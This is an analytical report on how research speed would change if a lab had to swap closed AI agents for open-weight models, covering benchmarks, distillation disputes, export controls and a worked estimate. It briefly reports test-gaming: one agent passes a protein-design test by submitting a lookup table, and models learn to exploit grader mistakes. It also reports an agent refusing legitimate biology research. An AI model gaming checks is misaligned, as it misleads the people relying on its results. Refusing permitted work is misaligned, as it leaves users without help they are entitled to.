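A more serious limitation is that the training tasks closely resemble the test. In both, the agent tries to raise a small model's score on a known benchmark, and Zheng and colleagues tested the adapted agent with only one target model. Cursor's Composer also improved most on the kind of work it was trained for. The adapted GLM-5.3 may be no better than the original at other research tasks, such as working out why a large training run became unstable.

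Even so, this is encouraging for a lab with the staff to adapt its fallback. If every successful run used ten hours on an H100 at $3 an hour, the 350 runs would cost about $10,500. Failed runs and fine-tuning a model as large as GLM-5.3 would add to that, but a mid-sized lab could probably afford the total. GLM-5.3 did the grading itself, so that step didn't require a closed model. A lab's records of its own experiments would probably also make better training material than public benchmarks, because they show the work the lab wants the agent to do.

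Fine-tuning can also reduce the hardware a lab needs. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), which describes a harness built for post-training, an off-the-shelf 35-billion-parameter Qwen model performed poorly as the agent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* reports that a model of the same size, fine-tuned on successful runs, scored 30.0 on PostTrainBench, the same as the much larger GLM-5.2. Those runs came from models weaker than GLM-5.2. A lab could run the fine-tuned model on one or two GPUs and use it for routine post-training.

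### Faster kernels and shorter experiments

Most of an agent's coding help does not shorten a training run once it has started, but help with GPU kernels can. A kernel is a small program that carries out an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a GPU.

Researchers usually write experiments in PyTorch, a library that comes with fast kernels for common operations. A new method, such as a different attention mechanism, may combine operations in a way that no existing kernel covers. PyTorch then typically runs them one at a time, writing each intermediate result to the GPU's main memory and reading it back. A custom kernel can run several operations in a row while keeping the data in the GPU's much faster on-chip memory.

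If an operation takes up a fraction *a* of each training step and a new kernel runs it *k* times as fast, the whole step runs 1/(1 − *a* + *a*/*k*) times as fast. With *a* = 0.4 and *k* = 3, training speeds up by 36%, and a three-week experiment finishes in a little over 15 days. If the operation takes up only 5% of each step, the same kernel speeds up training by about 3%.

KernelBench tests whether a model can replace PyTorch code with faster kernels that produce the same results. After a single day of benchmarking in July, scaling01, who is otherwise sceptical that Chinese models have caught up, placed Kimi K3 at the frontier alongside Fable 5 on this test and noted that such kernels save researchers time and money. Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

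Kernel writing suits an open-weight agent well. A program can check a kernel's output and speed, so developers can train models heavily on the task, and a lab can ask for fifty attempts and keep the fastest correct one. A lab short of chips would benefit most, since faster kernels let it run more experiments on the same GPUs. If K3 really matches Claude at writing kernels, losing Claude would do such a lab little harm in one of the few areas where an agent can speed up the experiments themselves.

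### Two tests from biology

Tests outside machine learning help show whether open-weight agents do well at research generally or only at the tasks their makers practise.

The UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether agents could rebuild specialised biology AI models (Muthupandiyan, Dur et al., *ReproBAIT*, 2026). Each agent got the original training data, a description of the model, and twelve hours on a modest GPU without internet access. All used the same simple harness. One target was ProteinMPNN, which proposes amino acid sequences that should fold into a given protein shape. The table shows how well the rebuilt versions recovered natural sequences, as a percentage of the original model's score, averaged over three attempts.

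| Agent | Given the full paper | Given only the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 109.5 | 101.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 92.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 76.7 | 67.9 |

K3 did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one week older, and clearly worse than Opus 5, which was slightly newer. Its position on software tasks was similar. Scores above 100 mean that Opus 5 optimised harder for this one measure, not that it built a better tool overall. All four agents matched a simpler tool for designing molecules, so that task did not distinguish between them.

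The hardest target was RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. K3 scored zero in every attempt from the abstract. Opus 5 reached about 60% of the original's score in two of six attempts and at most 7% in the other four. The structures from its two better attempts had no β-sheets, a basic element that nearly all the original tool's proteins contain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 100% by submitting a lookup table of known proteins. No agent clearly reproduced the tool, so the scores overstate the gap between open and closed agents on this task.

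Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tried Claude Fable 5, which refused to do the work. For a lab in a sensitive field, the best closed model may be of little use even while the lab has access to it.

The other test, *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026), covers data analysis. It uses 25 biomedical studies published between July and September 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoff dates as given by their developers. The agent gets the study's question and the name of a public data source, and has to download the data, clean it, choose a statistical method and report an answer. It passes if its estimate falls within the study's 95% confidence interval or, for some tasks, if it finds an association with the same direction and significance. The researchers also asked each model to guess the answers without data or tools.

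| Model | Guessing | With data and tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 75% |
| *Average* | 40% | 89% |
| **Open-weight** | | |
| GLM-5.3 | 27% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25% | 76% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 27% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24% | 56% |
| *Average* | 26% | 70% |

The gap between the averages partly reflects which models Li and colleagues chose. They didn't test Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro, and the small Qwen model lowers the open-weight average. But even GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model they tested, failed 19% of the time, more than three times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

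Some of the closed models' lead comes from better guesses. If we assume that a model passes every task whose result it can guess without the data, GPT-6 Astra solved 89% of the tasks it couldn't guess and GLM-5.3 solved 74%. This gap is only slightly narrower than the one in overall pass rates, so GLM-5.3 seems to be worse at the analysis itself. Li and colleagues describe agents choosing a different method when the paper left a choice open, misstating the conclusion after a correct calculation, and giving up when a data source failed. An AI lab's researchers would run into similar problems when using agents to analyse their own experiments.

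With 25 tasks, each task is worth four percentage points. A defensible analysis can also fail because it differs from the published one. Still, the result fits the pattern in post-training, where the best open-weight agents look close to the closed ones when a program can check each attempt, and further behind when the agent has to decide what a good answer is.

### Research without a target score

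Much of the research was already done before any of these tests began. Rank and colleagues had chosen the model, the skill to improve and the way to measure it. In a lab, a researcher might spend weeks deciding whether a skill is worth improving, and a poor choice can waste far more computing than bad code.

The effect on a lab refused access to closed agents depends on who makes those choices. Anthropic analysed Claude Code sessions and found that users still made most of the decisions about what to do. A lab that works this way loses little if its fallback has poor research taste, though it would lose more if it let closed agents pick its experiments. Even on a fixed goal, agents can repair code and rerun training but seldom change their initial strategy in response to the results, according to a study by Lim, Huang and others that Zheng and colleagues cite.

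Most of PostTrainBench's gains also come from teaching a base model what its maker's post-training would have taught it anyway. Labs more often want to improve a model that is already good. *MMPostTrainBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a 30-billion-parameter model that was already post-trained. The agents had eight GPUs and up to 24 hours to improve its understanding of images, sound and video or its ability to fix software from screenshots. The paper tested five closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, plus Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash. In 25 of 48 combinations of agent and task, the model ended up worse on average than it began. The best agent improved it by an average of 0.73 percentage points.

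If closed agents working alone can barely improve a finished model, a lab that can no longer use them loses little of this kind of work. Closed agents may still be better than open ones at assisting a researcher who is directing the project, but neither benchmark measures this.

Agents also had trouble judging their own results. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model an agent handed in was up to 5.4 points worse than the best one it had produced. Experienced researchers make such mistakes too, because results are often ambiguous. GLM-5.3 got scores of 37 and 53 on creative writing from two runs of the same task, so a similar gap between two training recipes might not mean that one is better. A good researcher would repeat the runs or find a more sensitive test before using a month of computing on the higher-scoring recipe. An agent that reliably noticed when results were ambiguous could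 save a lab more than one that writes code twice as fast, but there is little evidence on how open and closed models compare at this.

Longer projects would give agents more chances to notice and correct such errors. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked together for 104 hours on post-training Qwen3-4B. To check whether the model had really improved, the researchers scored it on a second set of tests that measured the same abilities with material the agents had never seen. All four agents were Claude Opus 5.5, so the experiment can't show how well a team of open-weight agents would perform over the same period.

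The agents in PostTrainBench and ReproBAIT also wrote their own training code, so they did not have to work with unfamiliar code. An agent in a large lab has to work with code that hundreds of people have written over several years, much of it undocumented and absent from any model's training data. A change that looks harmless may break another team's experiment elsewhere in the system. DeepSeek's test of V4-Pro on its own engineers' tasks comes closest to measuring performance under these conditions, but no published test compares newer open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed ones on a lab's private research code.

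## Whether new open-weight models will keep coming

Nobody can take Kimi K3.1 Pro back from a lab that has downloaded it, but if open-weight releases stopped, the fallback's backward-looking lag would grow by a month every month. If the lag starts at three months and the time horizons of closed models keep doubling every four months, the fallback can at first handle tasks about 59% as long as the closed frontier can. After a year with the same weights, that would fall to 7%. A lab could slow the decline by training the model further, as Cursor did twice with Kimi K2.5, but in the long run it needs someone to publish better models.

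### Alibaba keeps its flagship

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and offers it only through its own cloud and apps. It promised to release smaller versions soon, according to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) notes that Alibaba gave no date, though an earlier roadmap included a 27-billion-parameter model for local use.

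Before Qwen4-Max, Alibaba had opened only one model in its Max line, Qwen3.8-Max, in August, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch. The decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed was therefore less of a break than it looked when Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasted it with earlier Qwen flagships. Even Qwen3.8-Max was only partly opened. Digital Matters' *Mistral Large 4 vs Kimi K3 vs Qwen3.8* (2026) notes that the downloadable version handles only text, while the paid service also accepts images and video.

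Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have been more consistent. Moonshot released K3's weights within two weeks of announcing the model, and K3.1 Pro's weights are available too. Anyone can also download DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

For now, a lab cut off from closed tools loses little by not having Qwen4-Max. It came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published. It scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, but only 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, far behind Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. Labs with few GPUs may lose more, because Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion parameters per token, compared with 104 billion for K3.

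A lab can use the best open-weight model from any developer. If one developer stops releasing models, the lab is worse off only if that developer would have released the best one, and then only by the gap between that model and the next best. An event that stopped or slowed all developers at once would do far more damage.

### What a developer gets for free weights

Giving away weights lets a Chinese company win users it could not otherwise reach. A foreign business that won't send its code to a server run by Alibaba or Moonshot may be willing to run their models on its own machines. These users also supply their own GPUs, which helps a developer that is short of chips. Qwen has had more downloads than any other family of open-weight models, according to Bloomberg. Some users will presumably later pay for the developer's hosted service.

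Developers can also earn money directly from open weights. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a host that had a commercial agreement with Moonshot. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Mistral Large 4 come with their makers' own licences, which Digital Matters advises reading before selling the models as a hosted service.

When a developer releases a model's weights, rival hosts can sell access to it without having to recover the cost of training. A hypothetical developer that spends $100 million on a model and expects to sell 50 trillion output tokens needs $2 per million tokens to cover that cost. Alibaba charges $4.50 per million for Qwen4-Max, so a host that didn't need to recover the $2 would be a serious competitor. A developer whose model is clearly second-rate has few customers to lose this way and gains attention by releasing the weights, but it gives up more by doing so as its model gets closer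 to the frontier.

Security concerns could also lead a developer to stop releasing weights. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The owner of a closed model can block such requests or ban the customer, but Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, can do neither once someone has the weights. Amid concern about the cyber risks of open-weight models, Alibaba removed training data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's attack skills and kept data on finding and fixing flaws. Tencent and Moonshot have also adjusted their safeguards.

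Alibaba may have kept Qwen4-Max closed for commercial or security reasons. The commercial explanation seems more likely because Alibaba had kept every Max model before Qwen3.8 closed, but that is a guess. Commercial pressure may not affect all developers equally, since Alibaba has a large cloud business where it can sell a closed model. But the security problem gets worse for every developer as models improve.

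### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government could stop several developers at once from releasing open weights. In July, Trivium China, a research firm, discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai's parent company) about export controls that could change how they release weights.

On 16 October China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The proposed bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). An ordinary coding model would not obviously fall into either group. Companies could still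 export technologies on the restricted list if they followed the rules. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

The draft would require permission to deploy a model overseas if it contains restricted technology, but not to serve foreign customers through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). That difference alone would favour keeping models closed, but the draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

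So the rules should not affect models that labs can already download. This is less certain for new models, because their weights are not yet public. If the first release of a restricted model requires even a simplified licence, officials could delay or refuse it.

They do not appear to have used such a power so far. Some transfers have required advance registration since the day of the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Moonshot still published the weights of K3.1 Pro when it launched the model a week after the draft. Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max a month after it, but the timing is weak evidence that the draft was the reason.

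### The distillation allegations

Open-weight developers may also depend on the closed models they compete with. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government accused Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's outputs on a huge scale.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
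| June | Anthropic | Operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab | Nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts |
| September | NSA, FBI and CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | "Billions of tokens" from several US companies' models since late 2024 |
| September | Anthropic | Chinese labs including Alibaba and Moonshot | Nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, 151 million of them linked to Alibaba |

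The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes the June accusation, which Anthropic made in a letter to US senators. The September totals come from Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Anthropic said a campaign linked to Moonshot had used Claude to analyse surveillance footage, so not all of this activity was about coding.

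Outsiders can't easily check the numbers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Qwen-linked campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. Over that period, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a coding agent can make in a single task. Since engineers at several Chinese companies were also using Claude for ordinary work, outsiders can't tell distillation from programming by the count alone. Anthropic can see the prompts, which should make the difference much clearer, but it has not published the whole set.

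The three US agencies went further than Anthropic in describing what the outputs were for. They called distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). They also alleged that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Some of the replies came from American companies. On 24 July Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that called distillation a common and essential technique. The signatories wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful extraction rather than sweeping restrictions. Nvidia sells chips to developers of open models and Hugging Face hosts the models, so both have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic also has an interest. A memo from Fudan University (2026) observes that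 Anthropic's February announcement also argued for restricting chip exports to China.

Closed labs have little legal protection against distillation. US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale as of June, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that American companies were lobbying instead of suing because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

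### Learning from answers and from grades

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends many tasks to a stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to predict them one token at a time. For coding tasks, the developer can first run tests and keep only the answers that pass. Records of whole agent sessions are especially useful because they show which files the stronger model opened and what it did when a command failed.

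Imitation can also make reinforcement learning work sooner. In methods like Cursor's, the model learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing if every attempt fails. A model that solves a task once in a thousand tries has only a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If imitation raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 57% (1 − 0.9⁸). The model can then learn from its own successes and may eventually outperform the model it copied.

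A stronger model can also act as a grader. The weaker model writes several answers, the stronger one scores them, and the scores serve as rewards. This is most useful where no program can check the result, such as explaining why a training run failed. Open-weight agents did worst on work of this kind, such as training a model to write well, so losing a good grader could hurt their developers more than losing examples of working code. However, the weaker model also learns to exploit the grader's mistakes.

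### How much of the progress is borrowed

No one appears to have published a measurement of how much distillation has improved the leading open-weight models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified distillation's role in China's AI sector. The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model, one with a closed model's outputs and one without, but a developer accused of distillation has little reason to publish the results.

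A small amount of good data can matter a lot. GLM-5.3 became much better at post-training small models after learning from 350 runs of closely similar tasks. If each of Anthropic's 200 million exchanges yielded 1,000 useful tokens, an assumed figure, they would total 200 billion tokens. That is only 1% of a 20-trillion-token pretraining run, but it would be a very large amount for the later stages of training, where a model learns to work as an agent.

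The case that distillation explains most of the progress is weaker than the totals suggest. Operators linked to Alibaba accounted for about three quarters of the exchanges in Anthropic's September total. If the number of exchanges determined how good a model was, Alibaba's Qwen should have been the strongest open model, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 did clearly better than Qwen3.8 Max on DeepSWE. Moonshot may have chosen its prompts better, but it must also have done something else well.

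The allegation about Fable 5 also has a timing problem. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been available for a total of less than three weeks when Moonshot announced K3. Any data Moonshot collected in that time could have affected only the end of K3's training. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), does mention one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model.

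xAI's experience also suggests that copying is not enough, since its coding models were still poor in early 2026 although it had distilled OpenAI's.

People who credit the developers themselves can point to talent, computing power and published methods. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown about threefold a year since 2022, so their makers were spending heavily on their own training, though some of that data may have come from closed models. Moonshot and Cursor also improved Kimi models by doing further reinforcement learning themselves. Developers publish many of their designs and training methods, so a good idea at DeepSeek can soon help Moonshot.

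Distillation probably speeds up the last stages of training, and the developers' own work probably accounts for most of the rest. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and the agencies may have seen better evidence than they published.

### Cutting everyone off

If a closed supplier cuts off a lab that uses models but doesn't develop them, the lab's open-weight fallback is unaffected. The lab can even benefit indirectly from the model it lost if an open-weight developer has distilled it. The fallback would be affected if every closed supplier managed to cut off the open-weight developers too.

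Suppose open models currently improve as fast as closed ones, and a fraction *d* of their progress depends on closed models' outputs. If those outputs disappear and nothing replaces them, a lag of *L* months grows to *L* + *dT* after *T* months. The table starts from a three-month lag and uses a four-month doubling time for the horizon. The values of *d* are invented.

| Share of progress lost (*d*) | Lag after a year | Fallback's horizon relative to the frontier |
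|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 months | 59% |
| 10% | 4.2 months | 48% |
| 25% | 6 months | 35% |
| 50% | 9 months | 21% |

Even a modest dependence would therefore matter within a year. Researchers at the open-weight labs would also lose Claude for their own programming, which could slow them further.

But a complete cutoff would be hard to achieve. Anthropic's ownership rule already barred these companies during the campaigns Anthropic describes. The US agencies recommend improving detection, changing the responses suspected distillers receive, and sharing intelligence between companies. Customers can still go through resellers and cloud providers, and developers can keep using outputs they already saved.

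They can also replace closed teachers with open ones. The small Qwen model that matched GLM-5.2 at post-training had learned from weaker models' runs, so the teacher doesn't have to be very strong. Alibaba can now use Qwen4-Max to teach the smaller models it plans to release, so some of the flagship's abilities could reach the fallback even if the flagship itself stays closed.

### Open weights from outside China

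Open-weight developers outside China provide some protection against a change of policy in Beijing. They also matter to American labs because, according to Trivium China, Washington was moving to restrict Chinese open models while Beijing was considering limits on their export.

The French model Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, so it needs roughly a third of K3's memory at the same precision. It activates 49 billion parameters per token. Reflection's Beam and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are American alternatives. All three models scored well below Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn.

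Meta released the weights of its Muse Glimmer model in August and said it used distillation throughout training. If the teacher models were Meta's own larger models, no outside supplier could cut off its access to them. Few other open-weight developers have a closed model of their own that is strong enough to distill from.

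## How much research speed the fallback costs: a worked estimate

How much research speed a lab would lose depends on how much closed agents speed up its work and how much the fallback would. Evidence on closed agents is plentiful but hard to interpret. Nobody seems to have measured the fallback's effect at any lab, so the estimate below combines some evidence about closed agents with assumptions about open ones.

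### Timing programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them faster. The tools were from the era of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

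METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take a person twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people pickier.

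Agent transcripts avoid this problem, but they can overstate the speed-up because people give agents jobs they would never have done by hand, and the time saved on those jobs isn't worth much. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026 would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, seven staff members worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true speed-up.

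Surveys of a lab's own staff are even weaker evidence. When Anthropic cited one in a risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed out that earlier work had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

### Eight times the code

Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the effect on research, in a personal view that some colleagues dispute. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time coding, and their code output rises by a factor *M* while nothing else changes, then in a standard economic model their total output rises by a factor of *M*^*β*. If *β* is 0.5 and *M* is 8, researchers produce about 2.8 times as much as before.

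The estimate hardly changes if code and other work are poor or good substitutes for each other, and is between 2.7 and 3 in both cases. If they are poor substitutes, researchers move time away from coding once it gets faster. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if agents had made coding more than 20 times faster, which would have freed a lot of time for other work. If they are good substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a fivefold gain in code per hour is enough to raise output eightfold.

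The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is still as useful as it was. In METR's early trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for a value in the middle of that range, and allowing for agents helping less with high-stakes code, lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Researchers also now write things they would once have skipped, such as a web page showing the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

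That figure covers only people's work, and research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Multiplying labour by 2.8 while compute stays fixed then makes research only 1.77 times as fast. So eight times as much code can go with research that is less than twice as fast, even before discounting long-winded or barely useful code.

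### Twice as fast at Anthropic, no change at Google DeepMind

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate comes from ratings by Anthropic's models, and people still supervised the work. The rise suggests that agents were taking on a much larger share of research, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If Claude led a quarter of the work no faster than a person would, while someone supervised it, research would not speed up.

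Claude's judgement also seems to have improved. At difficult points in real research sessions, it chose the same next step as the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

In the most thorough outside study, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models improved 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period,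 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The multiple fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean AI sped up research by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This is close to Kwa's 1.77, but the agreement is partly luck, because the two estimates use different baselines. Kwa compared research with and without agents, while METR compared current research with a period when researchers already had some help from AI.

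Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI finds that capabilities began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and long before agents could do much research. METR's baseline mostly falls after that date, so the 2024 speedup doesn't explain METR's result, but a new training method could have caused another speedup. LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the points well (dprkay, 2026, in *dprkay's Shortform*).

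Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In its public August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up below 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just under 2x and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

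Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps things changed within weeks, or perhaps Kavukcuoglu meant faster engineering while the October report was about benchmark scores.

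The speed-up from closed tools in late 2026 could therefore be anywhere from slightly above 1x to about 2x, depending on the lab. A lab at the low end would lose almost no research speed if it were cut off.

### From shorter tasks to slower work

METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment and colleagues. A lag of six months is a reasonable middle value for December 2026, between the shorter lags on clear software tasks and the longer ones on harder work. With that lag and doubling time, the best closed agent can handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as the fallback can (2^(6/3.6)). ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time could be off by at most 10%, which would put the factor between 2.9 and 3.6.

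The lab does not become 3.2 times slower, because much of its work consists of tasks that both agents can do, and much of the rest of tasks that neither can. As with a faster GPU kernel, if an agent speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor *k*, the whole goes

1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*k*)

times as fast.

To see how a shorter horizon affects *a*, suppose a lab spends a tenth of its working time on tasks in each doubling of length from 15 minutes to 256 hours. If engineers trust the closed agent with tasks of up to eight hours, it covers five of the ten doublings, or half the work. The fallback's limit is about two and a half hours, so it covers a third of the work. The share of work covered therefore falls by only a third, even though the horizon shrinks by more than two thirds.

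The factor *k* depends on how often the agent fails and how long people spend supervising it. For example, on a task that takes eight hours by hand, an engineer might spend an hour instructing the agent and checking the result, then do the task by hand if the agent has failed. If the closed agent fails one time in eight, the task takes two hours on average, so *k* is 4. If the fallback fails one time in five, the average is 2.6 hours and *k* is about 3.

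Suppose the closed agent speeds up half the work fourfold, and the fallback speeds up 30% of it threefold. People then work 1.6 times as fast with the closed agent and 1.25 times as fast with the fallback, so a lab that switches loses 22% of its labour speed. These values are invented, though not wildly implausible, and describe a lab that relies on agents much less than Anthropic does.

### Experiments still need GPUs

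A researcher with a faster agent has more ideas to test but no more chips to test them on. Greenblatt models this in the usual way, by raising labour and compute each to a power and multiplying the results. Kwa notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a similar assumption. If labour and compute matter equally, research speed is proportional to the square root of labour, and the 22% loss shrinks to about 12% (1 − √(1.25/1.6)). An 18-month research programme would take about 20.4 months, or 20.6 with Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55.

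The table varies the invented values, keeping labour and compute equally important.

| Case | Labour speed-up, closed agent | Labour speed-up, fallback | Research speed lost | 18-month programme takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1.60 | 1.25 | 12% | 20.4 months |
| Fallback handles the same half of the work, threefold | 1.60 | 1.50 | 3% | 18.6 months |
| Fallback handles 30%, but fourfold | 1.60 | 1.29 | 10% | 20.0 months |
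| No AI at all | 1.60 | 1.00 | 21% | 22.8 months |
| Closed agent handles 80% tenfold, fallback 60% sixfold | 3.57 | 2.00 | 25% | 24.1 months |

Most of the lost research speed comes from work that engineers no longer hand to the agent. The lab loses 3% of its speed if the fallback agent does the same jobs slightly less efficiently, and 10% if it is equally efficient but can do fewer of them. A lab choosing between open-weight models should therefore care more about which it can trust with long tasks than which is quickest at short ones.

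It is uncertain how far compute limits research. If a lab has more good ideas than GPUs to test them, a weaker agent slows it very little. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described an extreme case, a future in which AI does all the research and only compute limits the pace. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). That suggests extra labour was still useful there, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

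### Why the same lag gets more expensive

When agents do little of the work, both labs spend nearly all their time on tasks that no agent can do, so having the better agent hardly matters. As agents take over more of the work, the difference between the two labs' agents has a larger effect on the total time.

In the starting example, the fallback provides 42% of the closed agent's extra speed (0.25 out of 0.6). If the fallback is always six months behind, this share implies that the closed agent's extra speed doubles every 4.75 months. The next table keeps the share fixed at 42% while closed agents improve.

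| Labour speed-up, closed agent | Labour speed-up, fallback | Research speed lost | 18-month programme takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.04 | 3% | 18.5 months |
| 1.6 | 1.25 | 12% | 20.4 months |
| 3 | 1.83 | 22% | 23.0 months |
| 10 | 4.75 | 31% | 26.1 months |

The loss levels off at about 35% because the fallback also keeps improving. The 42% may not stay fixed. It would rise if extra speed grew more slowly than assumed here, and fall if open models dropped further behind.

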